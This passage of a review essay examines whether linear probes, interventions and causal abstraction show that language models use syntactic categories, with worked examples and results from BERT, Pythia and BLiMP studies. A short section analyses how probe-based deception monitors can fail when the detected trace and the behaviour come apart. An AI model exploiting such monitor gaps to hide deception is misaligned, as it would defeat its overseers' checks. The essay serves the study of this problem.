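The largest gap in Harding's account is the question of which probes belong in the set G. She calls this an open problem, and the verdict on whether a state represents a property depends on it. If G leaves out the way the later layers decode the property, the intervention may miss the information they use. If G includes probes far more powerful than those layers, the intervention may have to damage the state badly before every probe's confidence drops. The choice also risks circularity, because it requires knowing how the model decodes the state, which is what the probes were meant to help find out.

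Harding suggests training many probes and treating them as samples from G. One variant trains each probe with random parts of the hidden state blanked out, so that it learns to find redundant copies of the information. Using many probes helps if they fail in different ways. But probes trained on the same labels and text can all miss the same information, and a large sample won't reveal this. All of Klein's probes, for example, were linear.

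The criteria may also be too permissive. A state that marked number for only a handful of common nouns could meet them, since it could carry information, help with predictions and sometimes be wrong. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists stricter conditions for a state to count as a belief. It must guide behaviour, be true where one would expect it to be, fit together with the system's other beliefs and occur across different domains. The last two conditions would be sensible additions for grammar, even though belief is a much stronger notion than representation. A state that represents subjects in general should do so in questions and passives as well as simple statements, and what it indicates about "keys" should agree with what other states indicate about the verb.

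The tests may be too strict in other cases. If two parts of a model each hold the subject's number and either is enough to get the verb right, ablating one won't affect the output. Each part would then fail the Use test, although removing both would prevent the model from predicting the verb correctly. Harding recognises that backup mechanisms can hide the effect of an intervention. Her layer-by-layer approach may detect the effect before the backup compensates, but only if the two copies don't feed into the same layer.

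Because of problems like these, Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions. Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and allow that the right theory for neural networks may differ substantially from those that philosophers developed for animals. Researchers can also credit models with linguistic knowledge using a concept other than representation. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, and treats such knowledge as a potential causal-explanatory structure. Researchers who use this concept have a different claim to defend, but inferring a causal structure from a probe's accuracy is no easier than inferring a representation.

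## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

The sixth premise is that the model uses the category in its later computation or its output, but "use" can be a weak or a strong claim. Suppose a probe classifies the hidden state for "keys" as plural, and an experimenter changes the state until the probe classifies it as singular. This will alter the hidden states in later layers, but so would almost any change, even a random one. It may also alter the model's output, perhaps by making the model less sure of the next word. But to support the premise, the output should change in the way the category predicts. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should now prefer "rattles" to "rattle", and it should still predict a verb.

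Many experiments establish only one of the weaker claims. For example, Chen and Chin's patching test on questions with "what" moved later hidden states in the expected direction in most models, but it didn't measure which words the models then predicted.

### Correcting errors through a probe

An early experiment went straight for the strongest claim. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues studied a recurrent language model that sometimes chose the wrong verb form. They trained probes to predict the subject's number from the model's hidden states, and used them to locate where the number information went wrong in sentences with agreement errors. They then used the probe to repair the state:

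h_new = h − η g

Here g is the gradient of the probe's loss, the direction in which a small change to h increases that loss fastest, and η is the step size. Subtracting g therefore moves the state towards the correct grammatical number. The model then processed the rest of the text from the corrected state and chose verb forms much more accurately.

This is good evidence that later computation responds to the direction the probe found, and does so roughly as it should if the direction represents number. It is weaker evidence about what the model does without intervention, because the experimenters supplied the correct number from outside and a gradient step can produce a state that no real sentence would produce.

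### Properties that a network does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether training preserves information that a network has no use for. If it doesn't, finding information with a probe would already be evidence that the network uses it. They used natural language inference, a task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They kept only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, 69,652 of 392,702. Tense was the same in every pair, so it couldn't help the network tell the three answers apart. For comparison, they trained other networks on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. Then they probed both groups for tense, using sentences in the past and the present.

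The probes did about equally well on both. For a network that averages its recurrent hidden states, accuracy was 82.8 percent when tense had been useless in training and 82.9 percent when it had varied, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Results were similar for subject number and object number. Across four network designs and three properties, probe accuracy was at most 2.6 points lower for networks trained without variation in the property.

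Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, with the same design, accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent for tense and from 76.5 to 67.7 percent for subject number, both still above chance. In artificial tasks, networks even encoded properties that the experimenters had added to the data as random noise.

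So a network can carry information that it doesn't need for its task. This doesn't show that language models fail to use grammar. These networks were older and smaller than BERT, and they inherited much of what the probes found. The subject's number is useful to a model that has to predict verbs, so whether such a model uses it remains open until somebody intervenes on its internal vectors.

### Removing a property by projection

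In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed using iterative nullspace projection to remove a property from BERT's hidden states, then measuring how much worse BERT gets at predicting words.

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and a linear probe for grammatical number has learned the weights w = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. The probe computes w·h, and a positive result means "plural". A plural word with the state (2, 1) gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and a singular word with the state (−1, −3) gets −3. To project a state, subtract w multiplied by the probe's result:

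h′ = h − (w·h) w

The plural word's state moves to (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The singular word's state moves to (−1, −3) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8), which is also (0.8, −0.6). The two states are now identical because they differed only along w, and the probe returns 0 for both.

Other states end up elsewhere on the same line, which runs through the origin at right angles to w. If plurals still tend to lie farther along that line than singulars, a new probe can learn to tell them apart. The experimenter trains that probe, projects again, and repeats the process until a linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. In two dimensions, a second projection would move every state to the origin and destroy all other information too. BERT-base's states have 768 dimensions, so many more projections are possible before that happens, but the number is still limited.

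Elazar and colleagues used a projection to remove directions from the vectors at the end of BERT, then passed the resulting vectors to the part that predicts words. In one version of the experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT was right about 94 percent of the time before the projection. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) | Words correct after targeted removal (%) |
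|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe could find the boundaries of phrases fairly well, but removing information about those boundaries from BERT's vectors made its predictions very slightly better. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.085. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a property can be easy to decode without mattering to the task.

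Six properties are too few to establish that there is no correlation, and the number of dimensions removed varies greatly among them. Comparing each property with its own random control is safer. Targeted removal lowers word-prediction accuracy by 28 points more than random removal does for coarse parts of speech, and by 44 points more for fine-grained ones. This is strong evidence that the removed directions matter to BERT's predictions. For dependency types, the difference is only about 5 points. Removing any 738 of the 768 dimensions ruins word prediction, so most of the 87-point drop for dependency types is not evidence about dependencies.

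Elazar and colleagues also checked whether the projection had removed more than the property. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra numbers and retrained the last step. When they restored coarse parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3 percent, slightly above the original, partly because the retraining itself helps. When they restored dependency types, accuracy reached only 73.8 percent, so the projection had also removed other information.

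BERT learned by predicting hidden words, and it got 57.0 percent of them right before anything was removed from its vectors. Removing information about coarse parts of speech reduced this to 33.3 percent, compared with 54.6 percent for random removal. Removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. For dependency types, the procedure continued until nothing was left in the vectors, and targeted and random removal both ended at 4.7 percent.

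Elazar and colleagues note that the effect for phrase boundaries might also be small because BERT uses them in earlier layers and no longer depends on them by the end. An intervention at one layer tests only whether the computation after that layer depends on the property.

### Testing what the grammar predicts

If removing the directions a probe uses to identify part of speech makes a model's predictions worse, the model depends on something in those directions. This doesn't show that the model uses the categories of noun and verb as a grammar would. Later studies therefore chose properties for which grammar predicts a particular change in the output when the property is altered.

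AlterRep, a method published in 2021, moves a state to the other side of the probe's boundary instead of onto it. In the two-dimensional example, the plural state (2, 1) would move to (0.8, −0.6) and then the same distance again to (−0.4, −2.2), where the probe returns −2 instead of 2. The experiment concerned relative clauses. In "The guard that the clerks trust ___ late", the blank is outside the relative clause, so the verb should agree with "guard". If the hidden state at the blank is changed to indicate a position inside the clause, a model that follows English grammar should become more likely to make the verb agree with "clerks". BERT's predictions shifted in this way, and Millière interprets this as evidence that BERT uses clause boundaries causally and in a way that generalises.

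In 2022, Lasri and colleagues tested whether BERT uses its encoding of grammatical number. They chose a task that can't be solved without number, which was picking the verb form that agrees with the subject. They then erased number from BERT's hidden states at different layers and measured agreement accuracy. If accuracy falls when number is erased from the noun's state at an early layer but not at a later one, the information has probably passed to the verb between those layers. They found that BERT relied on a linear encoding of number, and that it encoded number separately for nouns and for verbs. An experimenter who erased only the direction learned from verbs could therefore leave the noun's number intact and wrongly conclude that BERT doesn't use number for agreement.

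Millière thinks such interventions strongly support the claim that language models represent syntactic features, though he calls the evidence preliminary. The evidence is fairly convincing for grammatical number, because the prediction is specific and little else should shift the verb towards the predicted form.

### What an intervention takes for granted

An intervention that relies on a probe can only be as good as the probe. In 2022, Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved that a probe is likely to use features unrelated to its target concept, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Removing what such a probe finds will also remove some of those other features, and may fail to remove the concept.

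Projecting out a probe's direction can remove both too much and too little. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and the second does the same for the noun nearest to the verb. The two are equal in most sentences, so a probe trained on ordinary text may give them equal weight. Its direction is then (0.71, 0.71), and removing the component along it moves the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the origin, which erases the number of both nouns. But "The keys to the cabinet" has the state (1, −1), for which the probe returns 0, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The model can still choose the correct verb in sentences like this, which researchers use to test for grammar, and they may infer that it never needed the subject's number. A second round of projection would remove what remains of the subject's number, but also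 what remains of the nearest noun's.

In 2025, Canby and colleagues gave this conflict a measure. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention changes the property in question, and selectivity is how well it spares other properties (this is a different quantity from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity). They combine the two into a score for reliability:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

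An intervention that removes a property completely but has a selectivity of only 0.2 gets a reliability score of 0.33, while one that reaches 0.6 on both completeness and selectivity gets 0.6. Every method tested gained on one measure only by losing on the other. Non-linear interventions were nearly always more reliable than linear ones, and the more reliable methods had a larger effect on the models' behaviour. If a linear projection has only a small effect, the reason may therefore just as easily be a poor intervention as that the model doesn't use the property. No current method fully meets Harding's requirement that an intervention leave everything else unchanged.

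The controls need scrutiny too. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) examined whether models' explanations of their answers draw on what caused those answers. Some of the multiple-choice questions began with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. In three models, the endorsement raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations seldom mentioned it. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that recovered the endorsed option almost perfectly (R² = 0.95), and changing the model's internal state along it clearly affected the explanation. In all three repetitions, the effect was larger than that of a random direction with matched geometry, so by the usual standard the model was using the information.

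Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels and fitted another direction by the same procedure, so that it could carry no information about which option the expert had named. Changing the state along this direction produced 61 to 76 percent of the original direction's effect. Most of the apparent use therefore had nothing to do with the cue. Elazar and colleagues compared their projections only with random directions, and removing a fitted direction may do more damage than removing a random one simply because the hidden states vary most along it. Their result for coarse parts of speech would be more secure with a scrambled-label control, although the 28-point gap is unlikely to vanish entirely.

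Eftekharizadeh also notes that projecting out two directions of equal length can change the state by very different amounts, because each projection removes however much of the state lies along that direction. In a fourth model, the result did survive its scrambled control on one measure, but the edits were unequal in size, so the interpretation is in doubt.

### Splitting a probe into features

Several studies from 2026 aim to distinguish what a probe can detect from what influences the model. Most concern properties other than grammar, but they test the same inference.

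Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a linear probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B. Its AUROC was 0.98. The model had instructions to answer deceptively, and had to say whether statements were "True" or "False". They split the probe's direction into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of learned vectors, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. If feature i has the vector d_i and the activity f_i, the probe's reading is approximately

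w·h ≈ f_1 (w·d_1) + f_2 (w·d_2) + …

They ranked the 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe, measured by the size of w·d_i. They also ranked them by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to a small change in each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then removed various sets of features from the hidden state and counted how many answers flipped.

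| Removed from the hidden state | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1 | not given |
| 16 features that contribute most to the reading | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| 16 features to which the output is most sensitive | 5.4 | 0.06 |
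| 16 random features | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Removing the features best aligned with the probe changed the state more than removing the features high in both rankings did, but it had only a modest effect on the answers. So inspecting the probe's weights isn't enough to identify which features the model depends on.

The title suggests more than this, however. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 percent of the answers, so the direction does affect them. The features in the table's second row were also chosen using the probe, without reference to the model's answers, and they had nearly the same effect. But this selection also took activity into account. A feature with an alignment of 2 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.2 to the reading, while one with an alignment of 0.5 and an activity of 4 adds 2. Ranking by alignment alone puts the first feature ahead, even though it adds less. Tiwari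 and colleagues acknowledge that the failure is specific to rankings that ignore activity.

It is less clear that the answers changed as they would if the features represented truth. In one test with 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues regard this consistency as a sign of causal control. But the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so many more answers could flip in that direction. Of the "True" answers, 12 percent flipped, compared with 4 percent of the "False" ones. Removing features that simply favoured the word "True" would produce much the same pattern. The study also covers only one model and one layer.

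Klein cites this work and a study from the same year by Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, on logical validity, as evidence that a probe's accuracy need not reflect what the model uses.

### How general the gap is

The case closest to syntax comes from small Transformers trained on sequences of balanced brackets, where the correct hierarchy is known exactly. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports that the depth of a bracket, the distances between brackets and the identity of the bracket to close next were all decodable but differed in their causal roles. Hewitt and Manning's probes estimate depth and distance for words. A network can thus have a tree-like geometry while its output depends on some parts of that geometry more than others.

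*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested relations between broader and narrower concepts in four models. These relations could be decoded linearly in all four, with accuracies of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. In two Llama models, changing the internal state along the directions this decoding found also controlled the predicted words fairly well. In Qwen3-14B, the control was weak even where decoding worked. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a similar failure in a Gemma model, but does not establish whether it is specific to that model or to tasks with numerical answers.

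*Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports the most extensive negative result. It followed the Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through their training. By step 1,000, a probe could read the target property almost perfectly at every size. Steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the hidden states, had no appreciable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Only one combination gave a clear positive result, and in 48 tests one result of that size could easily occur by chance.

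Steering along a probe's weights assumes that the best direction for reading a property is also the right one for changing it. Suppose the first number in a state is the property plus some noise, and the second is the same noise. The ideal probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But when the property itself changes, only the first number moves. Steering along (1, −1) changes both, which produces a state unlike the ones the model normally computes. If steering has no effect, that therefore counts more against this way of changing the state than against the claim that the model uses the property.

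*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) also studied Pythia models and found a much more positive result. The models had to recall which of six possibilities the prompt had specified. At the end of training, a probe on the 1.4-billion-parameter model could recover the right one in 95 percent of the cases where the model had answered wrongly. An intervention guided by the probe repaired many of these errors. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the share of errors repaired by the intervention rose from 16 percent early in training to 51 percent. In the repaired cases, the information was present but the model wasn't using it properly, and the later layers could use it once the intervention had changed the state.

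How accurately a probe reads a property can differ from how much that property influences the model's output. The size of this gap varies with the model, the property and the method of intervention, and a probe's accuracy doesn't show how large it is in a new case.

### Probes as monitors

Developers also train probes to detect unwanted behaviour, such as deception, while a model is running. This use doesn't depend on the sixth premise. If some trace in the hidden states always accompanies deception, a probe can detect deception by reading that trace, even if the model doesn't use it.

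A monitor built on a probe will work only as long as the trace and the behaviour go together. Further training or an unusual prompt might change the behaviour and leave the trace alone, and the probe's accuracy on old data would not reveal this. In the experiment on Gemma, such a monitor would have reacted more to the removal that changed fewer answers. Removing the 16 features high in both rankings flipped 12 percent of the answers but shifted the probe's reading by only 0.05. Removing the 16 best-aligned features shifted the reading three times as much and flipped half as many answers.

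Klein adds that scores used for monitoring can reflect attributes such as gender or religion and still pass every accuracy check. Anyone who relies on such a monitor therefore has reason to test it on cases where only the behaviour or only a likely correlate is present. Evidence that the model uses the information also helps, because it is then harder for the behaviour to change while the score stays the same.

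### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is the most ambitious way to test whether the model uses what the probe finds. The researcher writes down an algorithm and checks whether the network behaves as if it were running that algorithm, including when the researcher changes an intermediate step.

A simple algorithm for agreement finds the subject, stores its grammatical number as a variable N, and chooses the verb form that matches N. To test whether a network works this way, the researcher needs a map that splits a hidden state into a part that stands for N and a part that holds everything else. Usually the map is a rotation, after which the first few coordinates stand for N. The test, called an interchange intervention, uses two inputs, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The guard near the doors". The researcher replaces the N part of the first input's hidden state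 with the N part of the second's, maps the result back to a hidden state, and lets the network continue. The same swap in the algorithm gives it the singular N of "guard", so it predicts "rattles" after "The keys to the cabinet". The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

This can also distinguish between rival algorithms. One that stored the number of the nearest noun would predict "rattles" for the first input before the swap and "rattle" after it, the reverse of what the subject algorithm predicts. A high score for the subject algorithm would be evidence that the network's output not only changes but does so in the way the category predicts.

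But the score depends on which maps the researcher allows. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions almost any network matches any algorithm. The argument is roughly that hidden states nearly always identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover the sentence from the state, find the subject and record its number as N. When the researcher swaps in "singular", the map has to return some hidden state for "singular, with the rest of this sentence", and it can return one from which the network predicts "rattles". The network only has to be able to produce each answer from some state, because the map supplies all the grammar.

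Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated the result in experiments, using non-linear maps to reach over 80 percent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn more generally that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of random networks. They compare this to a well-known brain scan of a dead salmon, in which standard statistics found apparent responses to photographs of people.

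Causal abstraction needs a linking assumption as much as the structural probe does, because it faces the same difficulty as probing. Almost every hidden state counts as encoding every grammatical property if the probe is unlimited, and almost every network counts as using those properties if the map is unlimited. Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear maps, so their conclusions depend on the assumption that the model encodes the variable linearly. They may miss a real algorithm if that assumption is false, but without it they may find one that isn't there.

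The proof is about which maps exist, but a researcher has to find one from limited data. A map that only memorized sentences would fail on new ones, so success on new words and constructions is still informative. Fitting the same kind of map to a random network shows how much the map can achieve by itself. If it reaches 95 percent on the trained network and 80 percent on the random one, the evidence for the algorithm is the 15-point difference. Méloux and colleagues similarly advise testing an explanation against explicit alternatives.

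### Can linguistics restrict the maps?

One suggestion, which has some merit, is that linguistic theory should decide which maps to allow. A theory of agreement implies that N should affect the verb's number but not its tense. It also implies that the same variable should determine the verb's number in statements, questions and relative clauses. A researcher can require a map learned from simple statements to pass the test in all three without further training. A map that had memorised sentences would almost certainly fail.

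These requirements restrict the algorithm and the range of test sentences more than they restrict the map. No theory of grammar implies that grammatical number should occupy a single direction, or that a rotation should be enough to find it. A theory stated in terms of Merge and Move does not involve vectors. The researcher still has to assume something about geometry and has to support that assumption with studies of networks.

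Disagreement between linguistic theories is also a problem, though more for some categories than others. In practically every theory, "keys" determines the form of the verb in "The keys to the cabinet rattle". A researcher can therefore rely on that claim without choosing between theories, which is partly why the evidence on number is the strongest there is. By contrast, Universal Dependencies and its surface-syntactic variant would supply different variables for the head of "to the cabinet", but neither scheme implies that the model should predict a different next word. An interchange intervention compares outputs, so it can't distinguish between the two schemes. The researcher could instead compare how easily maps of one kind fit each scheme, but the result might reflect the kind of map, just as the structural probe's better fit to Universal Dependencies may reflect the shape of that scheme's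 trees.

Linguistic theory can therefore provide a much stricter test of whether a model uses what the probe finds when theories agree on what should happen to the output, or when they make conflicting predictions about it. Phase theory and the simpler distinction between full and reduced clauses might provide conflicting predictions, if someone found sentences in which swapping the relevant variable should produce different words under each account. Without such sentences, a network that matches one theory's algorithm will also match the other's.

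## Whether probe scores predict grammatical behaviour

Interventions examine one model at a time, but we can also test whether probes detect grammar that models use by comparing many models. If probes do detect such grammar, models whose vectors let a probe recover more accurate syntax trees should also be better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

This expectation needs four assumptions beyond the six premises. A higher probe score has to mean that a model has more grammatical information to use, not just that it stores the information in a form that suits the probe. The model's choices between sentences have to depend on the structure the probe tests for. The behavioural test has to measure grammar and little else. Models also have to differ enough on both measures for a connection to show up.

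### Choosing between two sentences

The usual test of behaviour uses minimal pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The experimenter counts a pair as correct if the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For a GPT-type model, the logarithm of a sentence's probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For a BERT-type model, the experimenter hides one token at a time and adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens. The experimenter trains no classifier on labels, so the score can't come from what a probe has learned. Random guessing gets half the pairs right on average.

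*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known collection, with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each, grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena (later papers often count 13). A program generated the sentences from linguists' templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. On a sample of pairs, the majority choice of 20 crowd workers matched the intended answer 96.4 percent of the time, and individual workers' choices matched it 88.6 percent of the time. GPT-2, the best model tested in 2019, got 81.5 percent. It was nearly perfect on pairs like "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", but got only 70.6 percent on restrictions on forming questions, which rule out sentences like "Which is John fixing bikes?"

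*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often produce sentences that vary little in structure and have implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated the objection about meaning. "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, but its ungrammatical partner is equally odd, so the oddness shouldn't affect the comparison. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) reports that minimal pairs remain the most common test of models' syntax. It explicitly assumes that they indicate syntactic ability and doesn't enter the debate about whether they do.

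### Thirty-two models and three probes

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested the expectation directly on 32 models with between 14 million and 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of linear probe on Universal Dependencies (UD) parses of the Penn Treebank. The first was the structural probe. The second, the orthogonal probe, has the same aim but can only rotate the hidden state and then rescale each dimension. The third, the head-word probe, identifies each word's head, so it also recovers the direction of links. Before training, they subtracted each word's context-free vector from its hidden states to reduce the influence of word meaning.

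They also trained a control probe, because some models may have better hidden states in general, which could raise both scores without any connection through syntax. The control probe estimates the distance in GloVe, a set of static word vectors, between two words of the same part of speech. This distance depends on what the words mean, not on how the sentence is structured.

Agarwal and colleagues applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and fitted a straight line with one data point per model:

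accuracy on pairs = b₀ + b₁ × probe score + error

If b₁ is 0.133, a model whose probe score is 10 percentage points higher gets about 1.3 percentage points more of the pairs right. The table gives b₁ for all of BLiMP and for three of the phenomena. The p-value in brackets is the chance of a slope at least this far from zero if probe scores and accuracy on the pairs were unrelated. The p-values for single phenomena are corrected for testing 13 of them.

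| Pairs | Structural probe | Orthogonal probe | Head-word probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 0.133 (0.117) | 0.127 (0.157) | 0.000 (0.998) |
| Anaphor agreement ("themselves") | 0.165 (0.019) | 0.173 (0.002) | 0.102 (1.0) |
| Subject-verb agreement | −0.108 (1.0) | −0.119 (1.0) | −0.205 (1.0) |
| Filler-gap ("knew what many waiters find") | −0.028 (1.0) | −0.100 (1.0) | −0.125 (1.0) |

None of the overall slopes was significant. For subject-verb agreement, where one would most expect the tree to matter, the slopes were negative but far from significant. Adding the control probe's score to the equation lowered the structural probe's overall slope to 0.109. For the head-word probe, adding the control score significantly improved the fit, but the two scores together explained only about 9 percent of the variance.

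Anaphor agreement was the only phenomenon with a significant connection, and Agarwal and colleagues don't trust it. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on these pairs, so the slope depends on small differences in accuracy. They also argue that a syntactic probe could match a phenomenon by accident, because the control probe, which isn't supposed to measure syntax, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms such as "broke" and "broken" (a slope of 0.287, p = 0.009). This second argument is weaker. The control probe measures information about individual words, and irregular forms are facts about individual words, so that connection may be real. Including the control in the equation for anaphor agreement also left the structural probe's slope almost unchanged, at 0.168.

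#### One link at a time

Averaging probe scores over whole trees might hide a relationship with grammatical behaviour that exists for the few links that matter. Agarwal and colleagues therefore picked four difficult sets of sentence pairs, two on agreement and two on filler-gap sentences, and identified the link that each contrast depends on. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", that link is between "prints" and "aggravate". For each pair, they checked whether the structural probe found the link in the grammatical sentence and whether the model preferred that sentence. The two results match if the probe and the model both succeed or both fail.

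In three of the four sets, the model's and the probe's outcomes matched in only 40 to 60 percent of pairs for most models, which is about the rate that unrelated outcomes would produce. For example, if a model gets 70 percent of the pairs right and the probe finds 60 percent of the links, unrelated outcomes would match in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54 percent of pairs.

They also compared each model's whole-tree scores for the pairs it got right with its scores for the pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had significantly better scores for the correct pairs in at least five models. In 41 sets, no model showed a significant difference.

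### Could the comparison have missed a connection?

The models may be too similar for the regressions to show much. Overall accuracy ranged only from about 78 to 86 percent, and structural-probe scores on the same sentences from about 65 to 80 percent. With 32 data points and a p-value of 0.117, the 95 percent confidence interval for the overall slope runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.30. At a slope of 0.30, the 15-point range in probe scores would correspond to a 4.5-point difference in accuracy, more than half the actual spread between models. So the regression shows no significant connection, but a fairly substantial one remains possible. This objection applies less to the comparison of single links, because accuracy on those difficult sets varied widely.

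A model can also choose the right sentence without a full parse. To reject "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina", it needs to connect "prints" with the verb, but how it treats "every" doesn't matter. Most of the links counted in a whole-tree score are similarly irrelevant to the choice. The study of single links answers this objection only in part. Even when the probe finds the link, the model may have the wrong number for "prints" or fail to use that number when choosing the verb. Structural probes also tend to miss links between distant words and to attach verbs to attractors such as "vase", so some of the missing links may be the probe's mistakes. Finally, a GPT-type model has to predict "aggravate" before processing it, whereas the probe uses the hidden state of "aggravate" itself, and the verb's plural form may help the probe find "prints".

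UD may also be a poor target. When a sentence has an auxiliary, as in "have alarmed", the subject agrees with "have", but UD attaches the subject to "alarmed". Agarwal and colleagues had to discard such pairs, which left 236 of the 1,000 pairs in one agreement set and 345 of the 1,000 in the other. An annotation scheme that attached subjects to auxiliaries would fit these sentences better and might yield a stronger connection between probe scores and behaviour across BLiMP, but nobody seems to have tried this. UD's treatment of auxiliaries wouldn't explain the poor match in the pairs they kept, because in those pairs UD links the subject to the verb that agrees with it.

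### What a sentence's probability measures

The behavioural measure has its own problems. A language model's job is to predict text, and a grammatical sentence can be very unlikely. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, work out when probabilities are informative about grammar anyway. They treat a sentence s as the product of a message m that somebody wants to express and a variable g for whether the person expresses it grammatically:

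P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording and that errors are rare and usually small. If ε is the chance of an error and K is the number of different errors someone could make, then approximately

P(grammatical sentence) = P(m) (1 − ε)

P(same sentence with one error) = P(m) (1 − ε) ε / K

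Dividing the probability of the grammatical sentence by that of the ungrammatical one gives K/ε. The probability of the message cancels, which is why minimal pairs work. It doesn't cancel when the sentences express different messages. Suppose ε/K is 1 in 10,000, one message has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and another has 10⁻¹⁶. The likelier message written with an error then has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴, a hundred times that of the less likely message written correctly. In the same way, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", because people mostly write about one moon.

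This account gives no reason to expect a probability threshold that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, even in a model that has learned the grammar perfectly, although some critics have argued that a model with real knowledge of grammar should have one.

The argument supports some parts of BLiMP better than others. Swapping "annoy" for "annoys" hardly changes the message. But BLiMP also pairs "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" with "Rose wasn't boasting Mark", whose verbs mean different things, so the model's preference partly reflects how often people write about disturbing and boasting. Some errors on such pairs may have little to do with grammar, and we shouldn't expect a syntax probe to predict them.

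### Probing for grammaticality itself

A language model might represent a sentence's grammaticality separately from its message, even if the probability it assigns to the sentence reflects both. Two 2026 studies tested for this separation with probes that classify whole sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, usually from the hidden state of the final token.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, May 2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They used six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies. They then tested it on three English collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, including BLiMP, whose errors are much subtler.

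The probe scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80 to 88 percent of BLiMP pairs, depending on the model, while the models' own probabilities (averaged per token) did so in 75 to 80 percent. The difference was larger when the sentences weren't paired. For a random grammatical and a random ungrammatical sentence from BLiMP, the probe scored the grammatical one higher 71 to 79 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for probability. On paired sentences, however, probability was more accurate than the probe for anaphor agreement and ellipsis in all six models.

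To check whether the probe was just measuring probability, Wang and colleagues tried it on pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe was worse than probability at telling these apart, as a probe for grammar should be. The rank correlation between probe scores and probability was 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP and never above 0.47 on the other English collections. In four of the models, they also applied the English-trained probe to collections in six other languages. In most cases it separated grammatical from ungrammatical unpaired sentences better than probability did, but on Dutch minimal pairs probability did better in every model.

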